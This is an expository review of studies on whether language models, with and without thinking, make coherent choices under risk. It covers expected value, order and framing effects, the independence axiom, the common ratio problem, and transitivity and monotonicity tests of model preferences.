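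The formulas also require an agent's preference to reverse when gains become losses. If a model consistently chooses the safer option in both cases, no values of σ and γ can fit its choices, and β drops towards zero for either gains or losses. This may have happened with GPT-4.1, whose β for losses is 0.01. The fitted formulas predicted its choice rates with a root-mean-square error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 6 for people. As a group, people split roughly evenly over losses, whereas GPT-4.1 may have chosen consistently.

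Tak and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. For several models without thinking, the fit implied that a larger possible loss made a gamble more attractive, which suggests that these models had not understood the task. Qwen3 models with thinking weighted gains and losses about equally under neutral conditions.

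### Which part of the training matters

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference between the two clusters. Their evidence comes from open models that share an origin but differ in later training. The table lists β for gains first, then for losses.

| Model | With stated odds | With histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
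| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 309 / 130 | 1.41 / 0.01 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after preference tuning | 320 / 142 | 2.86 / 0.07 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, final version | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 / 509 | 21.7 / 10.6 |
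| Olmo 3 7B Think, after preference tuning | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 824 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, final version | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

With stated odds, the reasoning or mathematics version is far more decisive in every family. Qwen2.5-Math, an older model that works through problems step by step but has no separate thinking phase, did very well with stated odds but lost nearly all its advantage with histories. Skill in arithmetic therefore seems to be enough for stated odds, the easier format.

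Based on the Olmo snapshots, Ge and colleagues suggested that the two versions diverge mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example responses. They saw no systematic effect of the two stages that follow. In the first of these, preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The second is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Both versions go through all three stages after the initial text training.

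This fits the results for stated odds well. The β of Olmo 3 7B Think for gains had already reached the cap of 1,000 after supervised fine-tuning, although the cap would also hide any later improvement. The results for histories fit less well. On these, the model's β rose at preference tuning from about 22 to 1,000 for gains and from about 11 to 824 for losses. The 32-billion-parameter version also improved at that stage, from 418 to 1,000 for gains and from 355 to 563 for losses. Preference tuning may well have helped on this harder task. Reinforcement learning brought no such improvement, and the β for losses fell in both sizes.

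The order of training complicates the comparison further, because Olmo's developers trained the Instruct version from the fine-tuned Think version. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that they chose this order because the reasoning examples improved the Instruct version's mathematics and coding without making its answers longer. With stated odds, the Instruct version's β was therefore 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses before it was trained on conversational examples, and 309 and 130 afterwards. Those examples may have made it less decisive by weakening whatever the model had learned about comparing gambles. Or it may have become less decisive because it no longer thought before answering, as its developers had trained it to respond without a thinking trace (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

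*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined the same 7-billion-parameter snapshots on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. On average, the Think version lost 62% of the original model's diversity at supervised fine-tuning and 4% at preference tuning, then regained 4% at reinforcement learning. When the researchers suppressed its thinking by starting each response with an empty thinking section, accuracy on difficult problems fell sharply, but the answers remained just as similar to each other. Training itself had apparently narrowed the range of answers, whether or not the model wrote out any thinking.

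However, a model can phrase its answers similarly and still make inconsistent choices. On questions about contested values, the Think version's answers converged in phrasing but often contradicted one another, as a model's answers do when it chooses A in one run and B in the next. A better test would be to give Olmo 3 7B Think the gambles with an empty thinking section. If it still chose consistently, training would be the likelier cause of its consistency, and if its choices became erratic, thinking would be.

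This evidence weakens the claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models consistent, but does not refute it. Olmo 3 7B Think became highly decisive on stated odds before its own reinforcement learning began. But its fine-tuning examples came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Olmo's decisiveness may therefore come indirectly from reinforcement learning. The family also includes RL-Zero models, which skip fine-tuning and go from the initial text training straight to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues found that these models kept 93% of the original diversity, so reinforcement learning alone did little to narrow their answers. Ge and colleagues did not include the RL-Zero models, which would provide the most direct test of the claim.

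### Short explanations and mathematical ones

Most models came closer to maximizing expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for a mathematical one. Among the chat models, the short explanation usually raised the correlation with the expected-value maximizer, and the mathematical one lowered it again. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, since both kinds of explanation made it less like the maximizer than no explanation did.

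Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math barely responded to the requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the chat models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think did not respond to the request for a sentence but changed considerably when asked for mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that chat models, which lack training in mathematical reasoning, may respond to a request for mathematics with more words but no better reasoning.

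The wording of the prompts could also account for the result. The prompts required an answer of "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so many responses probably began with the letter. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the letter can't influence the choice. In those responses, any effect must have come from the request for an explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards, so their result is weak evidence about whether written reasoning helps.

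In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) told models to explain their thinking before answering. Older GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they did this than when they gave only an answer. Written reasoning can apparently help a weaker model compare gambles if the reasoning comes before the choice.

### Whether the reasoning models were thinking

Ge and colleagues do not report whether they turned thinking on for the models that make it optional, and the companies' defaults do not match the study's two categories. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.1* lists the model's default reasoning effort as "none". If the researchers kept that default, GPT-5.1, the reasoning model closest to the maximizer, answered without a thinking phase.

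Conversely, the study classes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, it adjusts when and how much it thinks unless the user overrides this. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, leaves thinking off unless the user requests it, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash API*. The study describes its own access only as a "unified interface". The study's two clusters are real patterns in the answers, but they may not separate models that were thinking from models that were not.

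The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that such a limit includes hidden thinking, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes a visible answer, and recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first. Because the study excluded responses without a valid choice, a tight limit could have removed the runs with the longest thinking. The estimate of about 20 valid answers per condition suggests that few responses were excluded. But if the limit did cover thinking, the study measured only brief deliberation and cannot show whether choices stay consistent when models think for many thousands of tokens.

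A similar improvement appears without any thinking phase. Mikaelson and colleagues turned off the built-in thinking of 15 OpenAI models and gave them a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (an imaginary currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They measured the sure amount at which each model switched away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so 9.5 counts as neutral. The switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Across generations, the models also became less sensitive to irrelevant changes in how the researchers posed the question, although GPT-5.4 was an exception among the smaller versions.

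Ge and colleagues placed the same two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, in different clusters. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from better training or from calculation that the models do without writing it down. Mikaelson and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that newer models are steadier because they calculate expected values, which stay the same however the question is posed. Half of their conditions asked for reasoning in the answer, so written calculation probably contributed as well.

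### Caution that looks like inconsistency

An agent can lose points on frame consistency for being cautious, because the loss questions mirror the gain questions instead of redescribing them. For example, someone with 10,000 in savings might worry about large sums but hardly care about small ones. In the second pair, this person would take the sure gain of 3,500 over the gamble and accept the sure loss of 3,500 to avoid risking 5,000. In the other two pairs, where the stakes are small, the person would follow expected value. A standard utility function with a relative risk aversion of 3 produces these choices, so they satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Yet the frame scores for the three pairs are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Across the six questions with stated odds, the person's correlation with the maximizer is about 0.71, which is lower than for any of the three frontier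 reasoning models.

Low frame scores and low correlations with the maximizer are therefore poor evidence that the chat models were incoherent. The order effects are much better evidence, since no attitude to risk can justify changing an answer because the options swapped places. The frontier reasoning models' choices barely changed with the order, which is an advantage on these gambles. This finding depends less than any other in the study on treating expected value as the right answer.

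A model can choose consistently without being risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote realistic scenarios in which a bad outcome had a fixed consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models were cautious in these scenarios, and rewording the prompt moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. In scenarios where a bad outcome meant less of something, such as revenue, the switching points moved by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model stays consistent when the situation points to a single rule, whether that rule is to maximize expected value or never to cross a threshold.

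At least one recent model is less steady than GPT-5.1 was in Ge and colleagues' study. In the imaginary-currency task, with thinking at the companies' default settings, swapping the order of the options had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but it moved Claude Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, almost a tenth of the gamble's expected value.

A model's attitude to risk can also change with the size of the stakes, which three pairs of options cannot reveal. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble in steps from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the gamble's expected value. For Claude Sonnet 5, that discount grew from about 10% to 24%. Growing more cautious as the stakes rise is compatible with consistent preferences, but a model that behaves like an expected-value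 maximizer with small sums may not do so with large ones.

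## The independence axiom and expected-value calculation

Gambles like those in the last section usually have one answer that maximizes expected value. The independence axiom sets a different standard, which an agent can meet whether it is cautious or bold. In symbols, for any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability α above zero:

L ≿ M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N ≿ αM + (1 − α)N

Here L ≿ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and N is the third lottery in both mixtures.

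### The common ratio problem

The best-known test of the axiom consists of two choices. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, use the version that Kahneman and Tversky made famous in 1979:

| Choice | Smaller prize | Expected value | Larger prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High chances | 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 |
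| Low chances | 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 |

The low chances are the high chances divided by four. In the axiom's terms, N is a lottery that pays nothing and α is 0.25. Most people take the sure 3,000 when the chances are high but the 20% chance of 4,000 when they are low. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

No utility scale can produce it. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. An agent that maximizes expected utility prefers the sure 3,000 if

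u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

and prefers the 25% chance of 3,000 if

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000)

Multiplying both sides of the first inequality by 0.25 gives the second, so either both are true or neither is. An agent that maximizes expected value satisfies the axiom by choosing the larger prize both times. An agent whose utility is the square root of the money also satisfies it, but by choosing the smaller prize both times, because the smaller prize has the higher expected utility in both the first choice (54.8 against 50.6) and the second (13.7 against 12.6).

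Prospect theory explains the human pattern by supposing that people give an 80% chance much less weight than certainty but see little difference between 20% and 25%. The violation can be small. Chambers and Echenique show that, with a standard set of prospect theory parameters that reproduces the pattern, raising the 25% chance to 27% is enough to remove it. A test that only records passes and failures would not distinguish this violation from a much larger one.

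### Consistency as a by-product of arithmetic

Expected value guarantees independence because the third lottery cancels out:

EV(αL + (1 − α)N) − EV(αM + (1 − α)N) = α × (EV(L) − EV(M))

Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the difference between their expected values by a positive number, so the one with the higher expected value before the mixing still has the higher one afterwards. Choosing by expected value also satisfies the other three axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because every lottery is assigned a number, and numbers can always be ranked consistently. Continuity holds because the expected value of a mixture moves smoothly from that of the worse lottery to that of the better one as the probability of the better one increases.

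A model can therefore satisfy all four axioms on gambles for money just by multiplying payoffs by probabilities and picking the larger total. Reasoning models could easily learn to do this from training on mathematics, since a gamble with stated odds looks much like a mathematics problem. High scores on the four axioms would then count as a single piece of evidence, because the same calculation would produce all of them.

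The resulting consistency is still real and useful to anyone who wants advice on gambles with known odds. But the expected-value rule can fail even when the question supplies all the numbers. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected value is infinite, so a strict maximizer would pay any price to play, but people offer modest sums. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) uses the game to examine whether models only give human-like finite bids or evaluate the risk coherently when the game's structure changes. A model that makes a finite bid must be using a rule other than plain expected value.

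### Testing the four axioms

Tak and colleagues wrote questions for each axiom and counted the share of cases in which a model's answers complied.

| Axiom | What the model compared | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same two options in both orders, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow | Declining to compare them, or changing the answer with the order |
| Transitivity | Every pairing of three options, including moral ones such as lying to save a life | Preferences that go in a circle |
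| Continuity | A sure $20 and a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100% in steps of five points | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | Two lotteries, first alone and then mixed with a third | Reversing the preference after the mixing |

Models with thinking enabled complied more often than those without it, across model families and sizes. On this basis, Tak and colleagues call using non-thinking models in economic or game-theoretic settings "fundamentally ungrounded" because these models often fail even basic requirements.

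Two of the tests measure something slightly different from the axiom they are named after. A model that always picks the first option fails the completeness test because of order bias, so thinking might raise the completeness score just by reducing order effects. The continuity test has the opposite problem. It usefully checks that a model doesn't switch back and forth as the gamble improves, but it can miss violations of continuity. Suppose a model refuses the gamble at 95%, accepts it at 100%, and would refuse it at any chance in between, however close to certainty. No mixture of $30 and $10 is then exactly as good as the sure $20, so the model violates continuity, but it still passes the test because it switches only once.

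### Why the independence test is easy to pass

The example that Tak and colleagues give for independence offers these options:

- **Option A:** a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- **Option B:** a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

The prompt also states that the model's goal should be to maximize its monetary gain. Before the mixing, the choice is between $30 and $20. Afterwards, A is still at least as good as B whatever happens, and $10 better two thirds of the time, which decision theorists call dominance. An agent needs only to prefer more money to less to get both questions right.

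Even an agent that shows the common ratio effect would pass. In the formula that Chambers and Echenique use for prospect theory, the values of A and B differ by g(0.67) × (w(30) − w(20)), where g is the weight the agent gives a probability and w is the value it gives a sum of money. This difference is positive however badly the agent distorts probabilities, because the same distortion applies to both options. The common ratio problem is harder because the agent has to weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning, and because the mixing turns a certain prize into an uncertain one.

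Most models seem to handle dominance well. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that its models uniformly respected it. The study tests six conditions, but its "independence" condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns the other options on offer and is separate from the independence axiom.

The instruction to maximize money weakens the test further. Tak and colleagues included it because the lotteries needed a known ranking before being mixed, but it also gives each question a correct answer. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes checking decisions against an answer key from checking whether they fit together, and points out that an agent can match the key on one decision while violating the standard elsewhere. Stating a goal moves the independence test towards the answer-key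 approach, so the test measures how well a model carries out an instruction rather than whether it has coherent preferences of its own.

The same instruction would invalidate even a proper common ratio test, because a model could calculate that the larger prize has the higher expected value in both choices. Also, not every model can make good use of such an instruction. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that telling chat models from 2022 to 2024 to act as rational investors who follow expected utility theory reduced human-like biases by only 3–4%. Thinking models' advantage on the independence test could therefore come partly from being better at pursuing a stated goal.

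If the other independence questions resemble the published example, a high score rules out serious confusion about the options but does not show that a model avoids the common ratio effect.

### Switching at equal expected value

Tak and colleagues' experiments on risk are more informative because their prompts did not set a goal. Each question offered a choice between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with an expected value 5% to 15% higher or lower. For example, a model might choose between a sure $20 and a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. The chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%, and the order of the options and the wording of the prompt varied.

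With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Models without thinking often responded weakly to the difference in expected value, and the choices of some hardly changed with it. These models included Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, so differences in training cannot explain the whole contrast.

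These gambles can detect caution, which the three pairs in the study by Ge and colleagues mostly could not. The agent with square-root utility refuses them all. Even the most attractive gamble, which has a 70% chance of winning and an expected value 15% above the sure amount, is worth only $80.50 to this agent when the sure amount is $100. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B accepted gambles as soon as they became slightly favourable, so it was close to risk-neutral. The fitted parameters support this, since its utility was nearly proportional to money and it weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated.

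The flat curves are harder to interpret because the square-root agent would also produce one, at zero, while satisfying every axiom. A flat curve means that expected value has little influence on a model's choices within this range. This may be a sign of confusion, but it does not by itself violate an axiom.

The sharpness of Qwen3-4B's switch is also weak evidence of how much its answers would vary in ordinary use. Tak and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, so repeating an identical prompt would have given the same answer.

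It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond plain gambles. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested language models, including reasoning models, and found that prospect theory often predicted how they approached risk. A model may calculate expected value when a question looks like a textbook gamble but respond more like a person when the same kind of risk appears in a story.

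### Choices that arithmetic does not settle

If consistency is a by-product of calculation, it should weaken when a question leaves out the odds or the payoffs. Several results from Tak and colleagues fit this prediction.

One experiment offered a prize for drawing a red ball from a choice of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most models almost always chose the first urn, a far stronger aversion to ambiguity than people typically show. Qwen3-4B showed substantial aversion even with thinking on. Olmo 3 7B Instruct largely followed the order of the options, which made it seem neutral.

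An agent can prefer the known urn for a bet on red and still follow expected utility theory, because it may suspect that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls. If it also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, it contradicts itself, because it would have to believe that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. Bini and colleagues based their ambiguity test on Daniel Ellsberg's original pair of questions, which cover both colours. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave the contradictory answers in all 100 responses. The example from Tak and colleagues pays only for red, so it does not show whether thinking models make the same contradictory choices.

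A model that treats every mix of balls as equally likely will calculate a 50% chance for each urn, so its choice between them has to depend on something other than this calculation.

The models also had trouble pricing ordinary goods such as a mug or a notebook. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. All the models Tak and colleagues tested showed the reverse. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B would sell for an average of $5.17 but pay an average of $7.89. If it traded at those prices, someone could sell it an object for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17, and make $2.72 each time. The endowment effect does not create this kind of money pump, because an owner who asks too much fails to make a sale.

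Tak and colleagues suspected that the models took selling to mean getting rid of something unwanted. They tried describing the object as an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy, but the average selling price was only $4.13. They also suggest that training models to be helpful may make them ask for a fair price instead of the best one they could get.

Strangely, Qwen3-4B also required less extra money to accept a longer wait for a larger payment. An agent like this might choose $20 today over $25 in a week, but give up the $20 for $25 in six months. The larger Qwen3-8B more sensibly required more money for longer delays, with and without thinking.

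Problems can also arise when no numbers are missing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, describes an experiment in which four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) had all the odds and payoffs. In separate sessions, each model chose between two gambles, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and set a selling price for each. A model that ranks gambles by expected value should put the higher price on the gamble it chooses, unless the two are tied.

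Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest, and the rate fell for all four models. In most disagreements, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people often do. Disagreement was rare on eight extra pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, which is another sign that dominance questions are a poor guide to how models handle trade-offs.

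However, the scoring exaggerates the inconsistency, because it counts equal prices as half a disagreement and some pairs had nearly equal expected values. A model that gave both gambles in such a pair the same price and always chose the safer one would score 50%, even though breaking a tie in favour of safety is consistent. Ties cannot explain why models sometimes put a clearly higher price on the gamble they had rejected. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in these models, but they were evidently not applying one expected-value ranking to both tasks.

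### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given a reasoning model the common ratio problem both with and without thinking. Bini and colleagues left the problem out of their six questions about preferences and tested only models that predate reasoning models.

Ge and colleagues came close to testing independence, but two of their pairs each lacked the matching choice needed for a test. One pair offered 3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of 5,000. Adding a choice between a 25% chance of 3,500 and a 20% chance of 5,000 would have made it a common ratio test. Another pair, a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, closely resembles half of a second well-known Allais problem. The missing half would offer 96 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 100, a 66% chance of 96 and a 1% chance of nothing.

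The results on risk suggest that Qwen3-4B with thinking on should pick the larger prize in both choices, if it weights probabilities as stated and values money in proportion to its amount. But the risk experiment always included a sure amount, so this prediction extends those results to choices between two uncertain prizes.

Randomness would complicate any comparison between thinking on and off. If the square-root agent chooses with some noise, following the formula from the last section with β set to 0.5, it picks the smaller prize 89% of the time when the chances of winning are high. When they are low, the difference in utility is only a quarter as large, so noise has more effect and the rate falls to 63%. The agent seems to show a common ratio effect even though its underlying preferences satisfy the axiom. A chat model with noisier choices could fail a test of the axiom for this reason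 alone, while a less noisy reasoning model with the same preferences passed.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) recommends comparing majority choices instead of exact rates. By this standard, the noisy square-root agent passes because it picks the smaller prize more than half the time in both choices. The paper shows that the test remains unbiased under several models of noise. An earlier survey of 143 experiments with people found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect in 78% of them, but when judged by majority choices, only 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse.

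A good experiment would use a hybrid model, repeat each question many times in both orders, and not tell the model what to maximize. It would need new numbers, since the 3,000 and 4,000 example is probably in the training data. The numbers should also cover a wide range, since Echenique and Tserenjigmid found that the effect weakens outside the range researchers have traditionally used. To measure the size of any violation, the experimenter could gradually raise either the lower or the higher of the two small chances until the model switches.

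A test of independence should also let the model answer that it cannot compare the options. As Helzner notes, the philosopher Isaac Levi showed that an agent who finds some options incomparable can produce the Allais pattern without violating independence. A reversal in forced choices therefore does not show which axiom has failed.

The most revealing version would replace the money with prizes that have no obvious price. A model could choose between a week in Rome for certain and an 80% chance of a week in Kyoto, then between a 25% chance of Rome and a 20% chance of Kyoto. It could still calculate expected values by making up a value for each trip. To satisfy the axiom reliably, though, it would have to make up values that favour the same city in both questions, and the prompt doesn't specify what those values should be.

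## Transitivity and stable rankings with thinking on and off

When options have no price, a model has to rely on its own values, and researchers can check whether those values form a single stable ranking. In the best-known check, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which state of the world they would prefer. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the models could not write out their reasoning first. The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and pooled the answers.

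### Fitting a utility to the choices

They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce each model's choices. In their formula, every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for answers that vary:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ converts a number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 98% for 2, so a model should choose more reliably between outcomes whose average utilities are farther apart.

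The formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and their preferences formed fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. For three outcomes picked at random, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

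Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend when models had to act on their choices. Each of 20 models picked one of two questions and then answered it. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. Part of this trend may come from order bias. If the questions appear in random order, a model that tends to pick the first one will make partly random choices, which produce cycles. Without the six models that had the strongest order bias, the correlation was −0.60. In a similar test with workplace tasks, removing the strongly biased models left a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.25. On average, the models that thought before answering had less order bias but were also more capable, so this study cannot isolate the effect of thinking.

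### Why a good fit may not extend to new cases

A set of utilities can fit every choice a model has made and still reveal little about its next one. For example, an agent that ranks outcomes alphabetically by their descriptions never has cyclic preferences, and a utility based on alphabetical position fits them perfectly. But the agent prefers an excellent kayak to a poor one only because "e" comes before "p", and it would also prefer an awful kayak to an excellent one. Testing the original list of outcomes for cycles would not reveal this. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) raises this objection to the earlier work and proposes testing instead whether a model's choices change accordingly when an outcome is made better or worse.

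Mazeika and colleagues had similarly varied the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved, and found that GPT-4o's utilities often followed a smooth logarithmic curve, although they dropped goods that fitted the curve badly. A model can handle such cases partly by comparing numbers. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that differ only in an amount, such as a sum of money, so their test depends less on such comparisons.

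A model's choices can also form a perfect ranking while its judgements of value conflict. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If one flight is worth $500 to the person, another is worth $420, and both cost the same, the price of one should have to change by $80. The models' average answers disagreed substantially, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. Ford and colleagues note that passing their test would establish consistency only for the items and prompts tested.

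### Seven versions of each outcome

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call each set of seven a ladder. One of their instructions gives the example of changing a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, and 100 passed all three checks.

One check tested whether each step up a ladder changed only the intended property. It was lenient, because the researchers dropped a ladder only if they had strong evidence against it. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed outright, so at least 91 of the final 100 had inconclusive results.

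For the main test, each version of an outcome competed against the same 30 unrelated statements. The model made each choice 20 times, ten in each order. This produced a curve for every ladder and comparison statement, which shows how often the model chose each of the seven versions over that statement. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary curves:

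| Version of the outcome | 1 (worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because it dips at version 5. Suppose the model prefers version 5 to version 4 when it compares them directly. It is evenly split between version 4 and the comparison statement but slightly prefers the statement to version 5, so its preferences form a cycle. With a larger dip, say from 60% to 40%, every preference in the cycle would be strict.

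A dip from 90% to 75% does not create a cycle in the majority choices, since both versions still beat the statement. It does violate the mixture model, in which each answer follows some transitive ranking but the ranking may change from run to run. If the model always prefers version 5 to version 4, that model's limit becomes:

1 + P(version 4 beats the statement) − P(version 5 beats the statement) ≤ 1

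This holds only if version 5 beats the statement at least as often as version 4 does. If every ranking puts version 5 above version 4, no mixture of those rankings can make version 5 beat the statement less often than version 4 does.

In direct comparisons, the models picked the better version in 91% to 99% of trials, which fits the earlier finding that models handle dominance well. These results also make the lenient audit less of a problem. Even if a step on a ladder changed more than one property, the model still preferred the higher version, so it should not have chosen that version less often than the lower one when each was compared with the same statement.

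### Strict monotonicity with thinking off and on

Strict monotonicity is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never dip. Ajayi and colleagues also tested each curve for a statistically significant upward trend, using the Jonckheere–Terpstra test on the individual choices. A curve can have such a trend despite a dip. Six models ran with thinking both off and on:

| Model | Strict monotonicity, thinking off | Strict monotonicity, thinking on | Significant upward trends, off | Significant upward trends, on |
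|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

All three GPT-5.4 models improved greatly with thinking on. Outside that family, Opus and Nemotron improved slightly and GLM-4.5 got worse, and the average change across these three was about −1 percentage point. The evidence that thinking makes preferences more coherent therefore comes mainly from one company's models.

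Ajayi and colleagues argue that thinking matters more than size. Nano with thinking on scored higher than Standard with thinking off, and Mini scored higher than Standard in both modes. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one. The scores don't follow general ability, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older chat model, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with thinking on. This could mean that coherence does not come with scale, or that strict monotonicity partly measures something other than coherence.

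Thinking helped least on religion and personal freedom. On GPT-5.4 Standard, it raised strict monotonicity from 56% to 90% for outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. For Mini, the score rose from 58% to 86% on global politics and from 29% to 36% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training text contains disagreement about religion and freedom, which the models reproduce. In their view, thinking brings out values a model already has but does not create a ranking where the model lacks one.

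The evidence for this explanation is thin. Only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom. Each ladder produces 30 curves, so Standard improved on religion from two passing curves to three, and Opus's improvement from 43% to 47% was also one extra curve. Odd wording in that ladder could explain the low scores. Ajayi and colleagues also argue that if thinking created coherence, it would help most where coherence was weakest. They did not find this pattern across topics, but they did find it across the GPT-5.4 models, where Nano started lowest and gained most.

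### How decisiveness can raise the score

A flat curve can pass the test. If every version of an outcome is much better than the comparison statement, a sensible model will choose every version 100% of the time. This flat curve is correct, but it does not show whether the model can distinguish the versions. A model that always picks the first option would also get a perfect score, because pooling the two orders would put every version at 50%. The direct comparisons rule out such extreme order bias in these models, but a model might still choose by order when a comparison is hard.

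Conversely, a model with sound preferences can easily fail if its answers to the same version vary. If its true choice rates matched the passing curve above and its 20 answers per version were independent draws, the observed curve would still dip somewhere about 60% of the time. A model that never chooses the first three versions and always chooses the last four would pass every time.

Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove much of this randomness, although commercial models do not always repeat an answer exactly even then. Even without randomness, a small change in wording between versions can tip the choice either way if two options are nearly tied, so a model with fewer near-ties will have fewer accidental dips.

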